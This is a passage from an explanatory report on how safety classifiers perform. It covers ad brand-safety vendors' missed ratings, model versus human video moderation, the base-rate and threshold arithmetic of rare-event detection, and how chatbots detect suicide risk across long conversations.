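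Rating a whole site avoids that gap but can miss individual pages that advertisers don't want to appear on. Fandom, which hosts fan-written wikis, has 50 million pages. It says that less than 0.08% of its content has been flagged as inappropriate, mostly by mistake, but that could still be almost 40,000 pages. A "safe" rating for the entire site would be correct for more than 99.9% of its pages but would miss all the inappropriate ones. Stored ratings of individual wiki pages can also become outdated, because anyone can edit a page after the vendor has rated it.

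Buyers suspect that vendors use stored ratings more often than they admit. In AdExchanger's *The Ad Industry’s Bot Problem Is Worse Than We Thought*, several buyers describe filters for automated traffic that seem to block whole domains based on their past record instead of checking each visit. That complaint is about bots, but vendors would be equally tempted to take the same shortcut when classifying content.

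### Adverts beside plainly unsafe pages

In 2024 the head of media at a multinational brand asked Adalytics, a research firm that sells its own advertising services, to review the brand's adverts. The brand's agency, buying platform and verification vendor had all told it that its campaigns were 100% safe. Adalytics found the brand's adverts on pages with crude sexual titles. It then asked marketers from several large companies to name pages they considered unsafe, and looked for adverts on those pages.

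Adalytics' *“AI” brand safety technology*, published that August, documents adverts from hundreds of major brands on such pages, mostly on Fandom. An IKEA advert appeared on a page whose title called for the lynching of Black people. Text in the advert's code indicated that someone had paid for DoubleVerify's brand-safety service.

DoubleVerify replied in *Upholding Accuracy* (2024) that an advertiser can put a publisher on an exceptions list, which overrides any warning about content, or can choose to monitor its adverts without blocking them. The company also said that the code in the screenshots it had seen belonged to services for publishers, not advertisers. Integral Ad Science made the same two points about settings and code in *An Update for Customers and Partners Following a Recent Adalytics Report*. But outside sources told Digiday that the Adalytics report had captured both kinds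 of code (*New Adalytics report raises new questions about use of AI systems*).

As the vendors say, an advert on a vile page does not prove a classification error, because the tool may have classified the page correctly but been set by the advertiser not to block the advert. But Adalytics also recorded the ratings, which do not depend on an advertiser's settings. Integral Ad Science gave the lowest possible risk rating, "very low", in all seven categories to a wiki page titled "Child pornography" and to another whose title was a racial slur in ornamental letters. It rated a CNN article about a space capsule high risk for adult content, and one about pumpkin spice lattes medium risk for alcohol. The tool had received the full page addresses, and it rated another sexual page high risk, so it was working at least some of the time. Integral Ad Science's reply does not explain the low ratings.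 The tool may have returned "very low" for pages it had never read.

DoubleVerify also called the results "manufactured", because the researcher had searched for racist terms. Searching for the worst pages can show that the tools miss some, but not how often they do. Adalytics acknowledges this and says it makes no claim about the accuracy of any tool or the number of adverts affected. Fandom told Digiday that the examples came from old wikis with hardly any visitors, but it then switched off adverts on such wikis.

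In February 2025 Adalytics reported a more serious case. During other work, it had found an archived page on an image-hosting site where an advert ran beside what appeared to be sexual imagery of a young child. The site and its sister site let people upload pictures anonymously and hide them from search engines. Adalytics alerted law enforcement and child-protection bodies. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed to Marketing Brew (*Legislators ask DoubleVerify, IAS for answers after new report*, 2025) that it had judged two of the reported items to be child sexual abuse material. Two US senators wrote to both vendors, Google, Amazon and two industry bodies to ask how this could have happened.

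Several large advertisers told Adalytics that their vendors had marked 100% of their measured impressions on the two sites as safe or suitable. AdExchanger's *Lawmakers Demand Answers From Ad Tech Vendors Allegedly Monetizing CSAM* reports that one marketer and one agency buyer searched their own records and confirmed that their adverts had run there, some next to graphic content, and that DoubleVerify or Integral Ad Science had passed every impression. This is better evidence than a screenshot because it combines the advert, where it ran and the vendor's rating.

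Integral Ad Science said that it was reviewing the allegations. DoubleVerify replied that it had correctly classified some of the site's pages as adult, that it had blocked tens of thousands of adverts there in 30 days, and that the site accounted for 0.000047% of the adverts it measured (about one in two million). The figure shows that few of its customers' adverts ran on the site, but it is not a miss rate. It is a share of all the adverts DoubleVerify measured, so it would be about as small even if the tool had missed every explicit page on the site. To calculate the miss rate, one would need to know how many explicit pages were up for auction and how many of those the tool passed.

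### Language models compared with people

Zefr, a company that sells brand-safety services for video, tested whether general-purpose models could replace human moderators. The test, reported in *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025), used 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, 500 for each of three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content, which some advertisers must avoid by law. Professional reviewers had marked 823 of the videos as belonging to the category in question.

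The models received each video's title, description and thumbnail, plus a transcript and either the first minute of footage or still frames from it. They answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the video featured alcohol, and a single "yes" flagged the video. None had special training for the task.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |
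| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.90 | $28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | $459 |

The Gemini models found about as many of the sensitive videos as human reviewers did and cost far less (about two cents a video for Flash-Lite, compared with about 65 cents for people). But they raised many more false alarms. The published precision and recall imply that Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged about 23% of the harmless videos, compared with about 6% for GPT-4o and 2% for people. GPT-4o tended instead to miss sensitive videos, and found only 64% of those about death, injury and conflict.

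Adding the video helped most in that same category, where it raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's F1 from 0.79 with text alone to 0.91. For drugs and alcohol it added only 0.01, presumably because people who post about alcohol tend to mention it in the text.

The comparison probably overstates how accurate the human reviewers are relative to the models. The models had to match labels the reviewers had written, whereas a senior colleague scored the reviewers by checking a sample of their decisions. Someone checking a colleague's label is likely to accept some doubtful ones that they would not have chosen themselves. The precision figures would also not hold on a real platform, because 55% of the test videos were sensitive and ordinary traffic contains a far smaller share.

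Some of the models' mistakes resembled those of a word list. All six flagged a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content. Two flagged a lawn-care company's video titled "grass dealer", and the Gemini models classified a video about sex toys as children's content. Every model correctly classified one video that the first human reviewer got wrong, because the models recognised the fictional serial killer Dexter in it.

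All six models are now long out of date, and current ones would probably do better. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a newer system already in use on a video platform. It labels sexually suggestive videos, clickbait and poor-quality content, and its developers trained part of it on one to five million human-labelled videos for each problem. The system reduced human labour by 27% to 85%. This suggests that platforms now trust such models with much of the work, but the labour saved does not measure how much harmful content gets through.

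### Why misses go uncounted

There are many studies of over-blocking by word lists because the publishers it harms can document it and have good reason to complain. A publisher knows what each article earned, can see when a campaign stops buying ad space, and can show that a blocked article was harmless by letting people read it. The studies disagree on the size of the problem but leave little doubt that word lists block a great deal of harmless news.

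A miss usually goes unnoticed, because the advertiser who paid for the advert seldom sees the page. Several media buyers told Adalytics that their vendors reported results for whole sites, not individual pages, so the buyers could not check for errors themselves. DoubleVerify said in its 2024 reply that no customer had expressed concern about the accuracy of its categories, but customers without page-level reports would have had little evidence of any errors.

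Vendors' own reports can also hide misses if the same classifier chooses where adverts run and later rates those placements. In the invented example from the start, the classifier let through 900 conversations, of which 10 were sensitive. If it rated those 900 again, it would report that 100% were safe, because it had already classified each one as safe. It would also report 100% if it had missed all 50 sensitive conversations. A rating of "100% brand safe" may therefore show only that the classifier gave the same result twice.

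The Adalytics reports disproved a claim of 100%, since one confirmed miss is enough to do that. The reports can't be used to tell whether a tool misses one unsafe page in ten thousand or half of them. When vendors cite 99% instead, buyers have trouble finding out what it is a percentage of. One advertiser asked Digiday whether the figure covered the few sites that the vendor looks at or the "4 billion other websites".

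The known misses are also unrepresentative. They come mostly from the open web because outsiders can inspect the code there. Reddit does not allow such code on its pages, and AdExchanger's *Adalytics Report Challenges Verifiers And Pubs That Claim 100% Brand-Safe Media* gives this as the reason Reddit was missing from the 2024 report, despite having far more unsafe content than Fandom. Academic work has not corrected this bias. Smith and colleagues studied reputable news sites, where false alarms are more likely than misses. Vargo, Hopp and Agarwal (2024) studied Reddit, but examined only one provider's ratings of it.

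Existing technology is enough to measure how many unsafe pages a tool misses. Someone would have to draw a random sample of the pages the tool had passed, weighted by how many adverts each carried, and pay people to read them. The sample would have to be large because unsafe pages are rare, and the vendor would have to hand over its page-level records. Neither DoubleVerify nor Integral Ad Science gave such a figure in its replies to Adalytics.

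## Thresholds, rare events and the arithmetic of errors

More than half of the videos in Zefr's test were sensitive, but very few messages in ordinary chatbot traffic are. OpenAI, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages, or one in 2,000, contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent. It put signs of psychosis or mania at 0.01% and heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot at 0.03%. When sensitive messages are this rare, even a gate that passes 99% of harmless messages will be wrong about nearly all the messages it flags.

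Rare messages can still come from many people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people.

The estimates are uncertain, partly because OpenAI needs a detector to make them. If that detector wrongly flagged 0.05% of harmless messages and nobody corrected for the error, the estimated base rate would be about 0.05% even if no message were sensitive. OpenAI warned that its figures might change materially as its methods improved. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) still described such cases as rare but gave no new figure.

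### From error rates to precision

Suppose a gate checks a million messages, of which 0.05% are sensitive. It flags 95% of the sensitive messages (its recall) and 1% of the harmless ones (its false positive rate). It therefore flags 475 of the 500 sensitive messages and 9,995 of the 999,500 harmless ones. Only 475 of the 10,470 flags are correct, so precision is about 4.5%.

In general, if b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate, the gate correctly flags a share br of all messages and wrongly flags a share (1 − b)f. Therefore:

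precision = br ÷ (br + (1 − b)f)

Better recall would hardly help here. If the gate caught all 500 sensitive messages, precision would rise only to 4.8%. The false positive rate matters far more:

| False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 475 | 9,995 | 4.5% |
| 0.1% | 475 | about 1,000 | 32% |
| 0.05% | 475 | about 500 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 475 | about 100 | 83% |

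Precision is 50% when the number of false flags equals the number of correct ones, which requires f = br ÷ (1 − b). Here f is just under 0.05%, or one false flag in about 2,100 harmless messages.

The flags are still informative, even though only 4.5% of flagged messages are sensitive. Before a message reaches the gate, the odds that it is sensitive are 1 to 1,999. A flag multiplies those odds by r/f, here 95, which makes them about 1 to 21. A flagged message is therefore about 90 times as likely to be sensitive as an average one.

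The ratio r/f is a property of the detector, but precision also depends on the base rate where the detector is used. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check the references in scientific papers, calculates that if 2% of references are bad, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flags will be false alarms. That is a precision of 4%, which implies that the model is only about twice as likely to flag a bad reference as a good one. Because r/f doesn't change with the base rate, a benchmark can rank tools correctly even if their precision in practice differs from the figures it reports.

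A classifier's precision depends on how common its target is in the conversations it screens. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examines Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Most of the researchers work for Ash's maker. Clinicians read a random sample of 600 real conversations and found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six, or 1%. A language model flagged 11 of the same conversations, including all six, so its precision was 54.5% and its false positive rate 0.84%. If only 0.05% of conversations involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury, the same error rates would give a precision below 6%.

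A false positive rate of 1% is therefore achievable, but many models do much worse. *AICompanionBench* tested 20 models as judges of conversations with AI companions and found false positive rates from 3% to 90%. Its harmless cases may be unusually hard, because most of the screening models had classified them as unsafe.

Computer security researchers met this problem long before chatbots. In 2000, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* applied the argument to software that searches activity logs for break-ins. In the paper's hypothetical example, computers write a million log records a day, and two break-ins leave traces in ten records each. If a detector flagged all 20 of those records, about two-thirds of its alarms would be genuine at a false positive rate of one in 100,000, but only about 2% would be genuine at a rate of one in 1,000.

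Axelsson worried most about the person who has to answer the alarms. Studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. No one had run such experiments with security staff, so applying the result to them was an extrapolation, but a plausible one for any gate that sends its flags to people. Staff time is also limited. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a "tiny group" at OpenAI cannot keep up with the disturbing chats it reviews. A gate that shows a helpline number automatically needs no reviewer, but users who often see the number for no reason may stop noticing it.

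### Choosing a threshold by cost

Whether a precision of 4.5% is acceptable depends on what each kind of error costs. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a miss, and suppose a message has probability p of being sensitive. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because the flag is a mistake only if the message is harmless. Letting it through has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when:

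p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two errors are equally harmful, the gate should flag messages that are more likely than not to be sensitive. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold falls to a probability of 1/101, or about 1%. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general form of this rule and the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate.

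Under this rule, a gate can be worth using even if most of its flags are wrong. Suppose each false alarm in the example counts as one unit of harm and each miss as 100. Without the gate, the 500 misses add up to 50,000 units. With it, 25 misses and 9,995 false alarms add up to 12,495. But if a miss counts as only ten units, the total is 10,245 with the gate and 5,000 without it. The gate is worth using only if a miss is at least about 21 times as harmful as a false alarm.

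One detector may therefore need several thresholds. A chatbot might reasonably show a helpline number at a probability of 1%, but an alert to a parent or the police does more harm when it is wrong and should require a higher probability.

The harm of a miss is the additional harm from letting a message through instead of flagging it. If seeing a helpline number would change the outcome for one person in 50, failing to show it does, on average, a fiftieth of the harm of one bad outcome. Such estimates are easy to get wrong. Elkan points to a well-known dataset of bank loans that assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although either refusal leaves the bank with the same cash flow.

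The rule also leaves open whose losses count. A company loses money when false alarms annoy its users, but much of the harm from a missed crisis falls on the user and the user's family. A company that considered only its own losses would probably set the threshold too high.

### Scores that are not probabilities

The cost rule requires a probability, and a detector's score may not be one. Scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 1% of messages scored 0.01 are sensitive. Many detectors' scores are not calibrated, for two main reasons.

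One is that the developers trained the detector at a different base rate. Sensitive messages are rare, so developers often give a model as many sensitive examples as harmless ones. The scores may be calibrated for that mixture but will be far too high for real traffic. Elkan derives a correction, which is simplest in terms of odds. If the base rate changes from b to b′:

new odds = old odds × [b′ ÷ (1 − b′)] ÷ [b ÷ (1 − b)]

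Suppose a detector trained on equal numbers of sensitive and harmless messages gives a message a score of 0.9, which means odds of 9 to 1 that it is sensitive. At a base rate of 0.05%, the corrected odds are 9 to 1,999, a probability of about 0.45%. Under the 1% rule, the gate should let this message through and flag only messages with an original score above about 0.95. The correction assumes that sensitive messages look the same in training as in use, and that harmless messages do too. This is doubtful if the developers wrote the training messages themselves.

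Overconfidence is the other reason. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested models that classify prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. It measured expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. Even the better models had an average error above 10%, and several made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence. Errors of that size make it pointless to apply a 1% threshold to the raw scores.

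Developers don't need probabilities if the scores rank messages correctly. They can try different thresholds on labelled messages, count the errors at each one, and choose the one whose errors do the least harm. But if a detector gives its mistaken flags the same extreme scores as its correct ones, no threshold will separate them.

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, found this problem in a small safety classifier that writes out its reasoning before it answers. At its default threshold, the classifier caught 76.9% of unsafe texts on average across nine test sets but also flagged 15.3% of safe ones. When the researchers raised the threshold until the classifier flagged no more than 1% of safe texts, its recall fell to 13.8%, and to zero on two of the test sets. Without reasoning, the same classifier had 40.0% recall at that limit, although its overall accuracy was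 lower.

Reasoning pushed the scores towards 0 and 1, including the wrong ones. In one case, the model initially gave a safe message a 9% chance of being unsafe, but raised this to 99% by the end of its reasoning. Combining the scores from both modes kept much of the benefit of each. The classifier had only eight billion parameters, and larger current models may behave differently. But the result shows that high accuracy at the default threshold is poor evidence of how well a classifier will work as a gate that must rarely raise a false alarm. It also suggests that the 95% recall in the running example is optimistic.

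### Errors over a long conversation

A gate that checks each message has many chances to make a mistake. With a false positive rate of 0.5% per message and independent errors, the chance of at least one false flag in a harmless conversation of 40 messages is:

1 − 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 18%

In practice, errors within a conversation are correlated. A novelist who spends an evening on a murder scene may set off the gate repeatedly, while someone planning a holiday never does. If the correlation were perfect, the gate would flag all 40 messages in 0.5% of harmless conversations and none in the rest. The true share of affected conversations is probably between 0.5% and the 18% expected if errors were independent. Correlation reduces the number of people who see a false flag but concentrates the flags on those who regularly write about difficult subjects, such as nurses and crime writers.

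Long conversations also give a gate more chances to catch a person in danger. A gate that catches 70% of relevant messages would catch at least one of three 97% of the time if misses were independent, but misses are correlated too. Stamatis and colleagues describe a user of Ash who had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and levels of risk. Ash's safety classifier did not react to later messages that used only the code, and it would presumably have missed further messages in the same code.

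### Classifiers in series and in parallel

Running a large model on every message takes a lot of compute, so developers often build a cascade, in which a small classifier decides which messages a larger one examines. Some AI developers screen biology requests this way. The cascade flags a sensitive message only if both stages flag it, so their recalls multiply. If the first stage catches 95% of sensitive messages and the second catches 90% of those it receives, the cascade catches 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of them.

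In return, the cascade raises far fewer false alarms. In the running example, the second stage receives 475 sensitive messages and 9,995 harmless ones, so its base rate is 4.5% instead of 0.05%. If it wrongly flags 10% of the harmless messages, about 1,000 false flags remain, along with about 428 correct ones. Precision rises from 4.5% to 30%, while misses nearly triple, from 25 to about 72.

Multiplying the two recalls gives the combined recall only if developers measure the second stage on messages that the first has passed to it. If they measured both recalls on all sensitive messages, the combined recall could be anywhere from 85%, if the stages never miss the same message, to 90%, if the second stage misses every message the first one does.

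Two classifiers can also run in parallel, so that a flag from either is enough. If their errors are independent, their miss rates multiply. With the same two recalls, only 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, of sensitive messages would escape both, but the false alarms would add up. Ash has a version of this design, because the chatbot can offer crisis resources whether or not the separate classifier flags the conversation. Clinicians confirmed 80 conversations about suicide or self-injury that the classifier had not flagged, and the chatbot had offered resources in 77 of them.

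### Why misses are hard to measure

Suppose developers test a gate on 300 messages they know to be sensitive, and it catches every one. The true miss rate could still be about 1%. If the gate misses a share m of such messages, its chance of catching n in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. With m = 1% and n = 300, that chance is about 5%, so the test cannot rule out a 1% miss rate at the usual 95% confidence level. When a test finds no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3/n, which is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who report operations without complications. To show that a miss rate is below 0.1%, developers would need about 3,000 known sensitive messages and no misses.

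They must also find those positives, and at a base rate of 0.05%, people would have to read about 600,000 random messages to find 300 sensitive ones. The clinicians who read 600 Ash conversations found six positives. The judge caught all six, but with so few positives, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is 54.1% to 100%.

Stamatis and colleagues also report that Ash never failed to offer crisis resources in the 600 conversations, which gives an upper limit of 3/600, or 0.5%, on the failure rate. This limit sounds much more reassuring than 54.1% because it is a share of all conversations, only 1% of which were sensitive. Failing in 0.5% of all conversations would mean failing in about half of the sensitive ones.

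Testers can write the positives themselves, though invented messages may be more explicit than real ones. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that no parental alerts arrived when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account, and that most of the tests may have ended before then. The testers' organisation answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough. Such a test can show that the system as a whole failed, but not whether the classifier missed the message or a later step went wrong.

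As with web pages, finding misses in real traffic means reading messages that the gate did not flag. In the running example, 25 of the 989,530 unflagged messages are misses, so a random sample of 10,000 would probably contain none. Stratified sampling uses the reviewers' time better. The developers group unflagged messages by score, sample more heavily from groups where misses are likely, and use the miss rate in each sample to estimate the number of misses in the whole group.

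Suppose that 20 of the 25 misses are among the 10,000 unflagged messages with the highest scores. Reviewers who read half of this group would find about ten and correctly estimate 20. Suppose they then read 5,000 of the remaining 979,530 messages and find no misses. By the rule of three, up to 0.06% of those remaining messages, or about 590, could be sensitive. The gate's true recall is 95%, but the reviewers could not rule out a recall of 44%. Reading 100,000 low-scoring messages without finding a miss would lower the upper limit from 590 to about 29.

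The Ash study used both kinds of sample. In the September sample, the judge flagged 318 conversations in only one or two of four runs, fewer than the three that the study later required. Clinicians reviewed the ones that Ash's safety classifier had not caught and found no case in which Ash had failed to offer resources. If Ash also responded properly in the ones that the classifier had caught, the failure rate just below the threshold is at most about 0.9%. That limit doesn't apply to conversations that the judge never flagged, which only the random sample of 600 covered.

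Reviewers' mistakes matter more as misses become rarer. If reviewers wrongly marked one in 1,000 harmless messages as sensitive, they would report about five false misses among the 5,000 low-scoring messages, which would scale up to nearly 1,000. A second reader can remove many such errors. In the Ash audit, two clinicians agreed on 332 of 343 conversations, and a third settled the other 11.

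## Detecting a sensitive situation in a conversation

The Ash user who invented a code for self-harm posed a problem that news articles rarely do. The gate has to classify a conversation while it is still going on, whereas a vendor usually rates an article after it is finished. The writer may also be the person in danger, and may have said so an hour earlier or not at all.

People often hold back what matters most, even from a doctor. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a study of 35 consultations in British general practices, in which only four patients raised everything they had wanted to discuss. Chatbots may have an advantage, because in another study the paper cites, people reported less fear of disclosing things when they believed their interviewer was fully automated. But a disclosure to a chatbot may be only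 a passing remark, such as a mention of bad sleep, in a request for something else.

A person in danger might not use any alarming words. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) contrasts explicit suicidal thoughts, such as "I want to kill myself", with implicit ones, such as "The world would be better off without me". Peart and colleagues report that in *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025), the model DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit statements but only 51.9% of implicit ones.

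Models can also respond more reliably to some warning signs than to others. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), models had an 85% chance of acknowledging any risk in their first reply when the user mentioned past self-injury, but a 27% chance when the user mentioned past suicidal thoughts. They were more likely to acknowledge risk as the user disclosed more.

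### How much of the conversation the gate receives

Suppose a teacher sends a chatbot ten messages in one evening. In message 1, he asks for help with an email about sick leave and mentions that he came home from hospital last week after a suicide attempt. Messages 2 to 5 are about the email's tone, and in message 6 he asks for a quick pasta recipe. In messages 7 to 9, he asks how to put his car in his brother's name, how to find someone to take in two elderly cats, and what to write in a thank-you card to a colleague. In message 10, he asks how to schedule an email for Sunday.

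A gate can check the latest message alone, a sliding window of recent messages (here the last four), or the whole history. Even if the detector were as good as a careful human reader, the results would differ:

| Unit | Text received at message 10 | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message | The question about a timed email | The suicide attempt, when he mentions it | The possible preparations in messages 7 to 10 |
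| Last four messages | Car, cats, card and email | The attempt, until message 5 pushes it out of the window; perhaps a pattern by message 10 | The link between the attempt and the pattern |
| Whole history | All ten messages | The attempt and the possible preparations together | Nothing here, but the gate may also flag the recipe |

If message 1 had said instead that he was emigrating to Canada, messages 7 to 10 could be identical, and a gate that flagged them would raise a false alarm. Only the whole history distinguishes the two cases, so classifying a longer unit can in principle reduce false positives as well as misses.

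Processing the whole history also takes more computation. A gate that starts afresh with each new message processes n(n + 1)/2 messages in total over a conversation of n messages. That is 55 for the teacher's conversation, compared with 34 for the window and 10 for the latest message alone. For a conversation of 200 messages, it is 20,100, compared with 200 for the latest message alone. Developers can avoid some of the repetition by storing intermediate results.

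A summary of the earlier messages is a compromise that takes less computation. In May 2026, OpenAI described "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of serious danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and can use them in later conversations. A note about the suicide attempt would help ChatGPT interpret the question about the timed email even if the teacher asked it in a new chat the next day. But the model that writes the summary has to identify which facts will matter, and it would probably leave out that someone wanted to transfer a car.

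OpenAI reported that the updates improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm. Across separate conversations, the improvement was 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time. The company did not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. It found no meaningful difference in users' preferences between responses in everyday chats, so the summaries don't seem to make ordinary conversations worse.

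Stamatis and colleagues report a real case that shows how much conversation history matters. The safety classifier for the chatbot Ash did not flag messages that a user wrote in a private code. But the user had explained the code to Ash earlier, and the chatbot recognised it and offered crisis resources.

### Having the history and using it

*Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how much ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao gain from earlier messages. The researchers wrote 12 English conversations, each with five user messages. In eight, the user came closer to suicide with each message, and in the other four the user was in severe distress but not suicidal. Three experts decided in advance how serious each message was and by which message a chatbot should have directed the user to outside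 help.

The researchers presented each conversation in three ways. They sent each message alone in a new chat, sent all the user's messages so far as a single prompt, and held an ordinary conversation in which the chatbot replied after each message. The single prompt also told the chatbot to consider all the information in it. Trained raters scored the replies without knowing which chatbot had written them.

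| What the chatbot received | Recognised a real suicide risk | Saw a suicide risk where there was none | Gave proper help in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message alone | 47 of 72 replies (65%) | 7 of 60 replies (12%) | 10 of 24 conversations |
| All messages in one prompt | 61 of 72 (85%) | 13 of 60 (22%) | 21 of 24 |
| Ordinary conversation | 51 of 72 (71%) | 11 of 60 (18%) | 12 of 24 |

The first two results columns show recall and the false positive rate, measured per reply. The false positive rates would be much lower in everyday traffic, because all the harmless conversations here were about severe distress. Combining the messages raised recall by about 20 percentage points but nearly doubled the false positives. The evidence for the rise in false positives is weak, because it consists of six extra cases from four scripts.

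In an ordinary conversation, where the chatbots had all the earlier messages, they did only slightly better than with the latest message alone. They also reacted late. By message 3, which contained the first clear warning sign, they had given proper help in 11 of 24 cases with the single prompt and in one of 24 with each of the other two formats.

The effect differed greatly between products, which the averages do not show. In ordinary conversation, Doubao responded in time on seven fewer of the eight scripts than it did with the single prompt, and Gemini on three fewer. ChatGPT responded in time on one more. Eight scripts are too few to rank the chatbots, but ChatGPT's result suggests that a live conversation does not have to make detection worse. The study also cannot separate the benefit of gathering the messages in one place from the benefit of telling the chatbot to consider them all.

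Peart and colleagues isolated the effect of spreading warning signs across a conversation. With three community mental health support workers in London, they wrote a conversation of 21 everyday messages and sets of five warning signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. The user mentioned all five signs in message 21 in one version, and one sign in every fifth message in the other. The support workers decided what kind of reply each case needed, from a gentle suggestion of support to putting the user's safety before the task, and chose almost the same reply for both versions.

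The table gives the percentage of replies to message 21 that at least suggested support, and the percentage that met the support workers' standard.

| Model | Suggested support: signs together | Signs spread out | Met the standard: signs together | Signs spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 71 | 59 | 3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 96 | 31 | 41 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 100 | 68 | 39 | 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94 | 57 | 26 | 4 |
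| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 99 | 97 | 87 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 91 | 68 | 59 |

The standard also depends on how forcefully a model responds, so the share of replies that suggested support is closer to recall. GPT-5.5 met the standard in only 3% of the spread-out conversations but at least suggested support in 71%. Grok 4.3 fell from 96% to 31% even on this easier measure.

The real drop may be smaller than the study found, because the researchers scored only the last reply. A model that suggested counselling at message 11 and did not repeat itself ten messages later would count as having failed. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning and used no system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), whereas the products people use have system prompts and often separate classifiers. The study also had no conversations in which several mild remarks did not together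 indicate a problem, so a model that recommended counselling whenever a user mentioned a late night would have scored well. Peart and colleagues suggest testing for this next.

Even so, the results make it hard to rely on tests in which the user states the problem clearly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that GPT-5's score on difficult mental health conversations rose from 0.273 in the August 2025 version to 0.926 in the October version. Peart and colleagues object that the distress in such tests is obvious, and that a model can pass them and still fail when the same distress emerges gradually.

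Both studies scored chatbots' replies, but a gate only has to classify. Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) tested classification directly in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*. They inserted 400 clinician-checked statements, some expressing suicidal thoughts and some not, at different depths in five psychotherapy transcripts and three synthetic ones. Forty-nine language models and eight clinicians then did the same yes-or-no classification.

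The models' F1 scores fell as the conversation before the statement grew longer, while the clinicians averaged 0.86 both with no earlier conversation and with 200 turns of it. Even at 200 turns, eight of the nine proprietary models scored higher than the clinicians. The best models' performance depended on the content of the earlier conversation as well as its length.

Repeating the instructions brought the scores on therapy transcripts almost back to their original level, with a median gain of 0.12. This fits the single-prompt result in the study by Liu and colleagues, where the prompt also reminded the chatbot what to do. The finding favors separate gates, because a developer can place a gate's instructions beside the latest message every time it runs, while a chatbot's safety instructions may be thousands of words back by the time they matter.

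Much of this research is in English. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) extends it to Chinese with a benchmark for judging suicide risk in context, built from messages in public Telegram groups. In a group chat, the gate must also track who wrote what, since one member's joke may follow another's farewell. Culture can matter even within one language. Peart and colleagues describe a test in which users expressed suicide risk through culturally specific references, such as planning to visit a place known for suicides. GPT-4o referred to the risk in 8.3% of its responses and GPT-5 in 41.7%.

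Human services have also judged danger one piece at a time. Peart and colleagues cite a British government analysis of domestic homicide reviews. In six of the reviews, practitioners said they might have assessed the risk differently if they had considered earlier assessments together. A British inquiry into 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services found that, at the last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk. Some may have become suicidal only later, but a gate trained on professional judgements could reproduce every one of them and still miss most of the people who die.

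### What deployed systems do

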